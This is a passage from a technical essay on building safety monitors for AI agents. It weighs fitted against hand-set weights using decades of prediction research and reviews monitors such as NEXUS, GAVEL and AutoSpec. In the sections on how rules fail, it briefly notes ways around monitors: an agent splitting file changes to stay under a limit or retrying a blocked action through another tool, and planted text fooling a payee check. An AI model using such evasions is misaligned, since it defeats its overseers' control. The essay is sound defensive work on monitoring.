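A large gap is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove a fault. Wei and colleagues compared a decision tree for mortgage approvals with a more flexible model. Where the flexible model scored applicants higher than the tree did, the biggest gap involved applicants with very high debts who had asked for preapproval. The flexible model gave preapproval a lot of weight, and an expert might well side with the tree. Where the flexible model scored applicants lower, the biggest gap arose because the tree was too crude.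 It gave a whole group of applicants the same probability, 0.652, while the flexible model sensibly gave lower scores to those with low incomes and large loans. The search can also return impossible inputs, such as a read-only command that deletes a file, unless the team excludes them from C.

### Correlated features and hidden reversals

Overlapping features often make a monitor seem to contradict its criteria when it doesn't. In the earlier "no backup exists" example, the monitor still treats a typical irreversible action as more dangerous, even though irreversibility has a weight of −0.11, because raising both features by one unit raises predicted harm by 0.28. The overlap also makes each weight's standard error about 1.7 times as large as it would be without the correlation, so the signs flip more easily between resamples. Testing the features together avoids these problems, using pairs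 in which one action is irreversible and has no backup while the other is reversible and has one. But if the designers meant irreversibility alone, with the backup held fixed, the negative weight does contradict their criterion.

A test can miss a reversal in part of the data when the monitor is correct on average. The monitor in the matched-pair example ordered 77% of all pairs correctly but only 40% of the pairs about messages. A readable approximation with a single weight for irreversibility would probably give that weight a positive sign and not reveal the reversal. The team can look for such reversals by fitting the approximation separately for each kind of action, or by finding where the monitor differs most from the trusted rule within each kind.

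However, searching many subgroups can produce false alarms. Suppose a monitor has a 10% chance of ordering any pair wrongly, and the team splits 200 pairs into 20 groups of ten. There is a 77% chance that at least one group will have three or more wrong orderings. The team should therefore write new pairs to retest a suspicious group before changing the monitor.

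## Human judgment, fitted weights and fixed weights: the evidence since 1954

A team whose monitor fails these tests could hand the decisions to human reviewers or replace the fitted weights with weights set by hand. Researchers have studied both options for decades in fields such as parole, psychiatry and university admissions. Most of the studies compare formulas with people, and many of the formulas had fitted weights, although people often cite the results in favour of simple hand-built rules.

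### Formulas against people

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked how best to combine a fixed set of facts into a prediction about a person. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts case by case, while in actuarial prediction, a formula or table combines them the same way every time. A formula can use any kind of fact, including a psychiatrist's impression of a patient as well as a test score. Meehl limited his question to predictions with a short list of possible outcomes. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended problems (Recht, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, 2025).

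By 1954, about 20 studies had compared professionals' predictions with a formula's. After a correction to one of them, the formula did at least as well as the professionals in every case, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). The professionals often had information that the formula didn't use. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after reading their files and interviewing them. A formula using only an aptitude score and the high-school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

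Two of the early formulas were hand-built. In one, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored parole applicants in Illinois by counting how many of 21 factors were in their favour, giving each factor equal weight. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men who had fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists were much worse than the formula at predicting parole failures, and they left many cases undecided.

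The other was a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Its developer, Wittman, weighted 30 ratings by judging how important earlier studies had found them. The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients, and the hospital's psychiatrists were right for 45%.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than human judges. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and judges in 6% to 16%. The judges' experience and the type of task made no difference to the overall result, but judges did relatively worse when the information included an interview. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had already concluded in favour of formulas in *Clinical Versus Actuarial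 Judgment*, a 1989 review in *Science*.

In an earlier summary of the same 136 studies, Grove and Meehl counted a difference in accuracy as substantial if it was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Formulas were substantially more accurate in 64 studies, people were in eight, and neither was in the other 64. The eight exceptions had no field or type of judge in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the extra information that people had in most of the studies.

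The formulas in these studies included fitted regressions, unweighted sums, tables and computer programs. The 10% advantage therefore supports a trained monitor as much as a hand-built one over a person judging case by case. When Grove and Meehl compared types of formula, fitted linear weights did best and simple sums of raw scores did less well. But summing raw scores is a poor test of equal weighting, because an exam scored in the hundreds affects the total far more than a grade average between 3 and 4.

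The 136 studies are weak evidence about whether a language model's verdicts are better or worse than a formula's, because a prompted judge fits neither side of the comparison. It weighs each case as a whole, as a clinician does, but it isn't a person. It also doesn't meet Grove and Meehl's requirement that a formula's predictions be exactly reproducible, because language models change some of their verdicts when rerun on the same input.

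### The broken leg

In Meehl's best-known example, a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A formula based on his habits predicts that he will go this Friday, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should put the chance near zero. A reviewer of an agent's actions can have the same kind of knowledge, for example that a database labeled "test" has held live customer records since yesterday.

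Meehl accepted that people can spot such exceptions, but he wanted to know how often they are right when they claim to have found one. He thought a person with a poor record should defer to the formula. Overriding a yes-or-no formula improves accuracy only if the formula would have been wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

Suppose a formula is right on 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer overrides it 80 times, correcting 30 errors and turning 50 right answers into wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. A reviewer who overrides it only 20 times and is right 15 times raises accuracy to 91%. A team should also count overrides that block an action separately from those that allow one, because a missed harm is usually worse than a false alarm.

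Seeing a formula's answer does not seem to be enough for people to override it wisely. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a set of online notes on this research, reports that formulas outperform even experts who have seen the formulas' results, apparently because the experts trust their own judgment too much. A broken leg is an unusually easy exception, because nobody disputes that the leg is broken and that fact alone settles the prediction.

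The case for individual judgment is stronger when the data omit important information. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes this argument about courts, where the missing information may be morally relevant, but adds that an algorithm can cover many more special situations than a traditional legal rule. If reviewers keep overriding a monitor for the same good reason, the team can add that reason as a feature.

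### Fitted, equal and random weights

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes studied how much a formula's weights matter. He called a linear model "proper" if its weights are fitted to the outcome, and "improper" if they come from anywhere else. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome. "Fitted" is the result on cases not used for fitting, and "best possible" uses the ideal weights for the whole dataset.

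| Outcome | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
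| Values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

In the first row, 29 clinical psychologists diagnosed 861 patients from 11 scores on a personality test. The two groups of judges in the next rows predicted the grades of the same 90 graduate students from ten features. The faculty ratings are of 111 other students, each described by three features, but the figure for judges is based on only 23 of them. The last row is an artificial task in which the experimenters used a formula to assign each ellipse a value.

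For the random weights, Dawes and a colleague chose the sign of each weight and had a computer draw its size at random, 10,000 times per dataset. On average, the resulting formulas did at least as well as the judges in every row, and equal weights did better still.

A model of a judge is a linear formula fitted to that judge's own predictions. It usually predicts better than the judge because it applies the judge's policy consistently. Dawes calls this "bootstrapping", which is unrelated to the resampling method of the same name. In the main exception, 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. When a later analysis rescaled the skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers they were modelled on. Ranking the firms by the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was right 80% of the time.

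A model of a judge is the closest thing in the table to a monitor trained on annotators' verdicts. Such a monitor can be more consistent than the annotators, but it inherits any mistaken priorities they share. In all five rows, equal weights predicted the outcome better than the models of judges, which is some evidence for choosing a hand-built rule over such a monitor. This evidence is limited to formulas with three to eleven features that someone had already coded. A guard model reads the whole text and may use facts that no one thought to code.

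Only the "equal weights" and "fitted" columns matter for comparing fixed with fitted weights. Equal weights predicted grades and faculty ratings better than fitted weights did, but predicted diagnoses clearly worse. Both rows about grades use the same students, so they count as one result, which leaves two results in favor of equal weights and one against. The amount of data may explain this pattern. The diagnostic study had 78 patients per feature, while the grades study had nine students per feature and the fit for faculty ratings used half of the students, or about 18 per feature.

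### Why the size of a weight matters so little

Small errors in a weight do little damage because the loss grows with the square of the error. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, gives the loss in explained variance as

loss = (β − a)ᵀ R (β − a)

where β lists the best weights, a lists the weights actually used, and R holds the correlations between the features. All variables are on a common scale. With one feature whose best weight is 0.9, a weight of 0.8 loses 0.1², or 1% of the variance.

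A wrong sign does much more damage. Suppose the best weights for two features are 2 and 1. The table shows how much of the best possible correlation with the outcome remains under two other choices of weights.

| Correlation between the two features | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 19% |
| 0 | 95% | 32% |
| −0.5 | 87% | 50% |

Equal weights work best when the features tend to occur together, because any sensible combination then ranks cases in much the same way. Wainer therefore says that each feature must be scored so that higher values predict a higher outcome, and that the features should then be positively correlated with one another. He advises leaving out any feature whose direction is unknown.

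Dawes adds that a feature should push the prediction in the same direction whatever the values of the other features. For example, deleting a file usually makes an action more dangerous, but deleting a file of leaked passwords may make it safer, and a single weight for deletion can't represent both effects.

People can usually tell whether a predictor should have a positive or negative weight. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' coded observations predicted survival. Dawes concludes that experts are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it.

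The results on equal weights therefore assume that somebody knows the signs, but a team and its training data may disagree about them. Equal weights also can't satisfy a criterion that ranks one consideration above another, such as irreversibility above leaving the project. Designers who hold such a criterion need unequal weights, and the flatness of the loss gives them some freedom in choosing them. If the features are uncorrelated, even designers who get the ranking backwards and use weights of 1 and 2 instead of 2 and 1 will produce scores that correlate at 0.80 with the ideal ones.

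Another disadvantage of fitted weights is that they reflect chance patterns and outliers in the sample used to estimate them. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from data. Grove and Meehl argue that if the best weights differ considerably between two clinics, an unweighted formula will usually do better at one clinic than a formula fitted at the other. A monitor fitted to one company's agents and deployed on another's could have the same problem.

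### How much data fitted weights need

Estimates of how many cases fitted weights need to outperform fixed weights vary widely. Dawes puts the number at 15 or 20 per feature, citing simulations from the early 1970s. In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, Dana and Dawes (2004) drew small samples from large real and synthetic datasets, derived weights from each sample by several methods, and tested them on the full dataset. They advised against regression weights unless there are more than 100 cases per feature or the predictions are far more accurate than is normal in social science.

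Minimally Sufficient's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression"* (2018), a statistician's blog post, explains the result as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Equal weights have a fixed error, while fitted weights vary from sample to sample, though less as the sample grows. The post also criticises Dana and Dawes for testing weights on data that included the fitting sample. But that overlap would help the fitted weights, so it can't explain why they did worse.

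*Simpler Isn't Better*, a dissertation that partially replicated the simulations, poses a more serious challenge. When the settings were limited to a range plausible for social science, equal weights performed quite differently from what Dana and Dawes had reported. The dissertation recommends ordinary regression except in the rare case where researchers have strong prior knowledge of how the model's parameters relate to one another. Knowing only the signs may not meet that condition.

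The evidence from real datasets is more favorable to equal weights. *Simple Regression Models* (2017) compared simple methods with state-of-the-art regression on 60 datasets, and equal weights often won, especially when the training set was small. At least one simple method did well on nearly every dataset, but none did well on all of them, so a team would still need some labeled cases to find out which one suits its problem.

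The disagreement matters for monitors of realistic size, such as NEXUS, the monitor for tool-using agents described earlier. NEXUS has nine features and about 240 fitting cases, or about 27 per feature, which is enough by Dawes's older estimate but far too few by the 2004 one.

Counting cases can also overstate how informative a log is. These thresholds come mostly from outcomes such as grades, where every case carries information. In a log of 1,000 actions with 18 incidents, a monitor with nine features has 111 cases but only two incidents per feature, so its fitted weights would be very uncertain even though the log passes the stricter threshold.

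### Simple rules with fitted weights

The whole-number points in a short checklist may come from data, even though the checklist looks hand-built. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) produces such checklists with software that selects a few features, fits a logistic regression to them, then rescales the weights and rounds them to whole numbers.

Jung and colleagues tested the idea on 165,000 criminal cases in which a judge had to release the defendant or set bail. Their rule used only age and the number of past failures to appear in court. A 20-year-old with one earlier failure gets 8 points for age and 6 for the failure. They estimate that if judges released everyone below 10.5 points, judges would release 84% of defendants instead of 69%, while the share who fail to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. The rule did about as well as a random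 forest (a large collection of decision trees) that used 64 features.

These are estimates because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under a different decision. The researchers therefore tested how much an unrecorded fact known to the judge could change the results. Even when they assumed that this fact tripled the odds of release and either tripled the odds of failing to appear or cut them to a third, the estimated failure rates typically changed by about one percentage point.

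On 22 other datasets, rules with at most five features and weights between −3 and 3 had an average AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for random forests. Jung and colleagues explain the small loss by treating simplification as random noise added to a good score. If scores for positive and negative cases follow normal curves with the same variance, and the noise has γ times that variance, then

new AUROC = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old AUROC) / √(1 + γ))

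where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noise with half the variance of the scores lowers an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.87.

This is good evidence for short, readable formulas, but their weights are still fitted. On the faulty incident log from earlier, the same procedure would give irreversibility a weight of −3, the most negative allowed, because rounding preserves the sign and irreversibility is the only feature.

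### Accuracy against a recorded outcome

All these comparisons score predictions against a recorded outcome. In the bail study, that outcome was close to the intended target, since the law in that jurisdiction made flight risk the relevant consideration, not public safety. A monitor's incident log may be much further from what the monitor is meant to detect.

Recht shows how the recorded outcome determines which predictions win. Take all the cases with the same features, and let q be the share with a positive recorded outcome. If everyone predicts a probability p for these cases and a judge scores them by squared error, the average error is

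q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. The best score therefore goes to whoever predicts the recorded rate. In the faulty log, a forecaster who predicts the recorded 1% for irreversible actions has an average error of 0.0099, and one who predicts the true 10% has an error of 0.0180.

Recht concludes that statistical rules win almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. This is too strong as an explanation of the 136 studies, because the proof compares methods that have the same information, and most of the people in those studies had more information than the formula did. The proof also doesn't show whether a team has enough data to estimate q. Recht's point about scoring still applies to monitors.

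Dawes considered a milder version of this problem. Critics objected that grades and diagnoses are short-term outcomes, and that human judges might better predict what matters in the long run. Dawes replied that nobody had given a reason to expect this or produced an example in 25 years. His reply is reasonable for outcomes that are merely distant, but it doesn't cover labels whose errors depend on the features. For example, the faulty log easily passes every threshold for fitting, but the weight fitted to irreversibility still has the wrong sign.

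Hand-set weights can't copy errors from a label, so they are attractive when no good label exists. Dawes gives the example of choosing graduate students for their long-term professional fulfilment, which nobody could measure for 20 years. He suggests combining test scores, grades and letters of recommendation anyway, because we know which direction each should count. He is extrapolating from outcomes that researchers could measure, and a team that sets weights this way can't compute a score that would reveal a weight with the wrong sign.

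In 1974, Denver's police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker, but opponents feared it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which properties mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights for stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, so the researchers weighted the three equally. The bullet with the highest score stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. Dawes notes that all but eight bullets were worse than some other bullet on both stopping power and harm, so any reasonable weights would have picked one of those eight.

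## Building a monitor by hand

A team can divide the work on a safety monitor much as the Denver bullet study did. The designers choose the features and weights, and someone or something else measures the features of each action.

### From criteria to points

Suppose the designers of a monitor for a programming agent consider an action more dangerous if it is irreversible, if it reaches outside the user's project, or if the user did not ask for it. They think irreversibility counts for more than the other two combined, and leaving the project counts for more than the lack of a request. They turn each criterion into a yes-or-no feature, worded so that "yes" always means more danger, which makes every feature's weight positive.

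The ranking then limits which weights the designers can choose. A feature that outranks another needs a larger weight, and a feature that outranks several others combined needs a weight larger than their sum. The smallest whole numbers that fit are 4, 2 and 1. Using 5 instead of 4 would matter little, since small errors in a weight's size do little damage.

In a weighted sum, a low value on one feature can make up for a high value on another. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, note that critics of such sums object to this "compensatory" property. Some actions are unacceptable whatever their other features, so the team adds absolute conditions, which decide a case regardless of its score. One such condition in the invented rule blocks any action that turns off the agent's activity log.

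| Action | Irreversible (4) | Outside the project (2) | Not requested (1) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a backed-up settings file in the user's home folder, unasked | No | Yes | Yes | 3 | Goes ahead |
| Permanently deletes a project folder, as the user asked | Yes | No | No | 4 | Human review |
| Turns off the activity log in the project's settings, as the user asked | No | No | No | 0 | Blocked |

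The first invented monitor, with weights of 1.5, 2 and −1, would reverse the order of the first two actions, scoring them 0.12 and 0.03. Some designers will dislike sending a deletion to review when the user asked for it. Those designers should change their criteria, and working through three cases on paper is an easy way to find out whether they need to.

The threshold depends on how many actions people have time to review. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions a day and reviewers can check 50.

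| Score | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 250 | 600 |

A threshold of 3 would send 70 actions to review, and a threshold of 4 sends 30. The team picks 4 and uses the remaining 20 reviews on a random sample of unflagged actions to look for harms the rule misses. At this threshold, the rule flags exactly the irreversible actions, and the other two features only decide which of them reviewers see first. Designers who want those features to matter more need more reviewers or a rule that gives irreversibility less weight.

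### Absolute conditions and their order

Once a monitor has several absolute conditions, their order matters. Anthropic's Claude Code checks a user's "deny" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides any narrower exception. Docker's software for running agents checks deny, then allow, then ask. If a user allows all commands for the version-control program git but adds an ask rule for pushes to a shared server, Claude Code will request confirmation before each push, while Docker's software will push without it.

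A condition can also cover a combination of features. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" lets an agent have at most two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a monitor instead counted these properties as three features in a longer sum, other features could add up to the same score, and the monitor could not single out the dangerous combination.

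The team should record the reason for every weight and condition. Otherwise, later maintainers will be afraid to change them or will do so without understanding why they were chosen. *SHE* (2026), which describes a safety system for agents, gives a useful format. Each rule has a record of its rationale, the harmful pattern it targets, its exemption for harmless cases, its priority and the past cases that support it.

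### Who measures the features

A rule about irreversible actions needs a way to decide whether each action is irreversible. The tool's developer can declare it, a program can search the command for keywords, or a language model can judge it. A declaration takes little effort and is consistent, but it applies to every use of the tool, and whether a deletion is reversible can depend on whether a backup exists that day.

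Keywords can fail for simple reasons. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) used them to sort agents' tools into classes such as destructive and financial. The keywords classified 47 of 54 hand-sorted tool names exactly right. An early version treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, so it wrongly matched the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Fixing this and one similar error raised the share of successful attacks that the rules caught from 61.6% to 70.1%, with no change to the rules.

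A trained classifier or a language model can measure features that keywords can't, such as whether a message contains a threat. But using one reintroduces labels and their problems. If nearly all the irreversible actions in a detector's training examples were file deletions, it may not recognise that sending an email is also irreversible. The email would then miss the four points that the formula gives for irreversibility. A team that uses a learned detector should therefore test it with matched pairs, as it would test a trained monitor.

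### Weights that nobody chose

A feature's scale can affect the total score more than the feature's weight does. Suppose the designers add the number of files an action changes, at one point per file. An action that changes 50 files then gets 50 points, and whether it is irreversible hardly affects the total. Dividing the number of files by the largest number on record causes the opposite problem. If one action once changed 10,000 files, changing 50 adds only 0.005 points. Giving one point to any action that changes more than 20 files avoids both problems.

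A feature's effect on the total score depends on how often it occurs as well as on its weight. Paruolo and colleagues measure a feature's importance by the share of the variation in the total score that it accounts for. In the invented day of 1,000 actions, 3% are irreversible and 12.5% reach outside the project. Irreversibility has twice the weight, but it accounts for 41% of the variation, while reaching outside the project accounts for 42%. The weights still apply when two actions are compared directly, so the ranking criterion is unaffected. But frequency affects which kinds of actions fill the review queue. At a threshold of 3, 40 of the 70 flagged actions would be reversible.

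Unit weighting standardises the features, so a feature's frequency directly sets its points. Dividing each yes-or-no feature by its standard deviation would give 5.9 points to irreversibility, 3.0 to leaving the project and 2.2 to the lack of a request. If irreversible actions fell to 0.8% of the total, irreversibility would rise to 11.2 points without anybody deciding it should. For yes-or-no features, it is simpler to assign the points by hand.

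*Purely analytic composites* (2026) points out that overlapping features also gain influence, even after standardising. In an example from Paruolo and colleagues, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administration. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, teaching accounts for 66% of the variation in the total and publications for 23%. A monitor that gives separate points for "irreversible" and "no backup exists" has the same problem, and can avoid it by awarding the points once if either is present. Adjusting the weights may not be enough, because in many of the six published indices that Paruolo and colleagues studied, the correlations meant that no set of non-negative weights could achieve the stated importance.

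### Rules with a learned score: NEXUS

*NEXUS* combines hand-built rules with a logistic regression. It reads an agent's plan before the agent carries it out, and either allows it, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or sends it back for revision. Nine rules cover matters such as missing permissions, irreversible steps, network access and overspending. A separate check looks for passwords, sensitive files and suspicious addresses in the details of each step. Each violation has a severity, and the regression gives the plan a risk score between 0 and 1. NEXUS then goes down a list and stops at the first line that applies:

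1. Two or more critical violations: block.
2. One critical violation: block if the score is at least 0.75, and otherwise ask the user.
3. A high-severity violation: ask the user.
4. A medium-severity violation: send the plan back for revision.
5. No violation from the lines above, but a score of at least 0.70: ask the user.
6. Anything else: allow.

Because of this order, the score can never override two critical violations. Even if training gave irreversibility a negative weight, the error would affect only plans with at most one critical violation.

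On 128 test plans, of which 103 were unsafe, the rules alone and the full system each had an F1 of 0.949 at telling safe plans from unsafe ones, while the score alone had an F1 of 0.549. These results seem to strongly favor hand-built rules. The paper argues that the score did worse because a single score can't represent problems such as overspending or unclear requests.

Another result in the same paper contradicts that explanation. Logistic regression, used as an ordinary classifier on the same nine features, also reached 0.949. With five more features from the check on each step's details, it reached 0.970. The weak version had used a cutoff of 0.70 and caught only 38% of the unsafe plans, with no false alarms. The ordinary classifier caught 94%, the same as the rules, so the gap in the original comparison came mostly from a bad cutoff. A fair comparison would give both methods the same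 information and tune both on the same validation data.

The remaining differences are tiny. The paper's counts for NEXUS, 97 unsafe plans caught and one false alarm, give an F1 of 0.965 instead of 0.949. The classifier's precision and recall also give 0.965, so its improvement to 0.970 amounts to one fewer false alarm.

The score moved 35 plans from "ask the user" to "block", all correctly, and raised the share of plans that got the right response from 37% to 64%. A hand-built rule that blocked on any critical violation would have made the same 35 corrections, but it might also have blocked plans that only needed confirmation.

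All of these numbers warrant caution. The researchers generated 420 of the benchmark's 428 plans from their own templates, so the test plans closely resemble the ones they had in mind when writing the rules. The paper reports 300 plans for training, 63 for validation and 128 for testing. That adds up to 491, so some plans must have been in more than one set. The results for the rules alone also conflict. One table implies that they missed six unsafe plans in total, and another implies that they missed 16 in the sensitive-data category.

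Other benchmarks are more informative. AgentHarm has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests that often call for the same tools, and NEXUS was given only the tools. Both the rules and the full system scored 0.591, while flagging everything would have scored 0.667. No choice of weights could have helped, because the harm depended on the user's intent, which the plan did not show. On 200 plans that the researchers wrote without using the rules' vocabulary, NEXUS scored 0.881 and the language model GPT-4o scored 0.956. Flagging everything would have scored 0.904, since 165 of those plans needed some intervention. NEXUS is much faster, taking about 0.2 milliseconds per plan compared with more than a second for GPT-4o.

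NEXUS did better on R-Judge, a public collection of agent records, where it caught 86% of the unsafe records with 86% precision. Kekatos and colleagues tried five generic rules on the same collection and caught 24% of the unsafe records. The quality of a hand-built monitor evidently depends heavily on who writes the rules and what information is available.

### Rules over concepts inside the model: GAVEL

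Rules about plans can't detect a chatbot that is slowly talking someone into a scam. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) applies rules to concepts that a detector finds in a language model's activations. Its nine rules use "and" and "or" to combine 23 concepts, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxes. The rule for tax scams fires if the model both makes a threat and discusses taxes at any point in the conversation, but not if it only discusses taxes.

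The detector is a small neural network that recognises concepts from the monitored model's activations. To train it, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 300 short examples of each concept, then asked the monitored model to revise each example while thinking about the concept, and recorded its activations. Anyone can change a rule without retraining the network.

GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 across nine categories of misuse, and almost no false alarms on harmless conversations about similar topics. A classifier that the researchers trained directly on the misuse categories had an AUROC of 0.97 and flagged 7% of the harmless conversations. When the researchers padded harmful conversations with harmless chatter, GPT-4's detection rate as a judge fell to 12% for conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL still caught more than 85% in every category.

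GPT-4.1 wrote both the concept examples and the test conversations, so these results probably overstate the detector's performance. GAVEL raised false alarms on 8.8% of ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. That may be too many for a system that interrupts users.

GAVEL also shows how much a learned detector can change the effect of a hand-built rule. When Rozenfeld and colleagues kept the same rules but trained the detector on activations from a different part of the model, recall on racist content fell from 100% to 31%. Reading the rules would not have revealed the problem, because they had not changed.

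*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) develops the same idea, with records of which rule caused each refusal. Operators can also test rules before using them. They run the model once with the rules turned off, record its internal features, and calculate what any combination of rules would have stopped. These calculations matched the deployed rules' results to within a percentage point. Testing is worthwhile because two of the rules, for cybercrime and misinformation, fired on 9% of the prompts in XSTest, which measures needless refusals.

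### Rules that change with the labels: AutoSpec

A team can also write the first version of the rules itself, rather than learn the features, and let software revise them. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from an expert's rules and a set of agent records labeled safe or unsafe. The software finds the records that the rules misclassify and searches for conditions that separate the missed dangers from the false alarms. It then revises the rules by adding or dropping conditions, adding exceptions or adding alternatives. It keeps the version with the highest F1 and repeats the process.

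In AutoSpec's running example, a rule flags every network call. Nine of the false alarms come from scripts that install software packages, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a script that steals credentials, so AutoSpec adds a second branch to flag scripts that read credentials and contact an outside server.

For agents that run code, the experts' rules missed one unsafe record but raised 31 false alarms. For simulated household robots, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe records. On tasks that AutoSpec had not learned from, its rules reached an F1 of 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. Its headline F1 for robots is higher, at 0.933, but covers all 52 unsafe records in the dataset, so it can't come from new tasks alone.

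AutoSpec's rules look hand-built, but it chooses them using labels and can change any criterion. In the faulty incident log described earlier, where reviewers had prevented most irreversible harm, a rule that flagged every action would have an F1 of 0.035. Adding the exception "unless the action is irreversible" would raise this to 0.039, so AutoSpec's scoring would favour the edit. Ma and colleagues used careful manual labels in their experiments, but for deployment they propose using people's approvals and rejections, which are much less reliable.

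A designer who reads the new rule will notice the exception and can reject it, which is an advantage over an ordinary classifier. In a small study, ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules 4.8 out of 5 for how easy they would be to modify, and a language-model classifier 2.7. A team that uses such a tool should have a person approve every edit, and compare each one with the stated criteria before looking at the change in F1.

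### How hand-built rules fail

A rule can't detect something it has no feature for. In one R-Judge record, a user wants a guest to have access to a smart lock between 2 and 3 p.m., and the agent grants permanent access. NEXUS's rules detected only that the grant succeeded until the developers added a check for permanent permissions. Kekatos and colleagues found that 136 of 483 recorded attacks ended in an action outside their five classes, such as editing a calendar or a spam filter. Such gaps are hard to foresee, which is another reason to review a random sample of unflagged actions.

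Some dangers arise only from a combination of steps. For example, an agent might read a sensitive file, summarise it and then send the summary to an outside address. NEXUS at first judged each turn separately and missed all 95 dangerous turns in its test sessions. After its developers added a memory of exposed data, accumulated permissions, repeated attempts and total cost, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms in 25 harmless sessions. The developers wrote these sessions themselves, so real ones will be harder.

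Missing interactions cause false alarms too. The generic rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested fired on 70% of successful attacks but also on 29% of harmless runs. They consider this good enough for choosing cases to review but not for blocking. The rule about money transfers fired on 11 of 25 harmless banking runs. When they limited it to payees who had never appeared in the account's data, false alarms fell to six, but the share of successful attacks it caught also fell, from 79% to 70%.

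Rules also go out of date. Ma and colleagues point out that developers keep updating an agent's model, tools and prompts while its rules stay the same. A threshold can fail even if every weight is still right. If the invented agent's workload tripled, a threshold of 4 would send 90 actions a day to reviewers who can check 50, and they would either fall behind or start approving actions without checking them. The team should put a review date next to each threshold and recount the scores after every major change to the agent.

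Finally, agents and users adapt to rules they know about. An agent barred from changing more than 20 files at once can change 15 twice, so limits should apply to a whole session. *SHE* includes an instruction not to retry a blocked action through another tool, but that only works if the agent complies. Users who tire of reviews may begin every session with a blanket request to do whatever is necessary, after which every action counts as requested. The designers can prevent this by counting an action as requested only if the user named it.

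Attackers can manipulate the information a rule relies on. Kekatos and colleagues found that planted text could make their check treat an attacker's account as a known payee in 94% of the banking runs it would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by trusting only answers to lookups the agent itself had made, which stopped every attack of this kind in their tests without adding false alarms. The fix would not help against an attacker who controls the system the agent queries.

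## Building the stated criteria into a trained monitor

A team can build its criteria into a trained monitor without setting every weight by hand. It can use the criteria to label the training data, choose the monitor's input features, limit the weights that training can assign to those features, or write the instructions given to the monitor with each case.

### Labels written from a policy

Anthropic derives the labels for its constitutional classifiers from a constitution, a document that lists allowed and forbidden content. In one example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals. Language models write prompts for both categories, and each prompt is labeled with the category it was written for. The developers then disguise many of the prompts with translations, ciphers and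 known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards).

This method keeps tired users' approvals out of the data, and no reviewer has already removed the harm from it. The team also controls how often features occur together. In the earlier example where most irreversible actions happened in test environments, a generator could write equal numbers of them for test environments and live systems. The weight on irreversibility would then be positive even if the monitor had no feature for the environment.

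But a policy may not rank the actions it forbids. Suppose it forbids both irreversible actions and actions outside the project, and the designers consider the irreversible ones worse. Both kinds are labeled "dangerous", so a logistic regression trained on a balanced set gives the two features equal weights. To convey their ranking, the designers would need graded labels or pairs of cases with the worse one marked.

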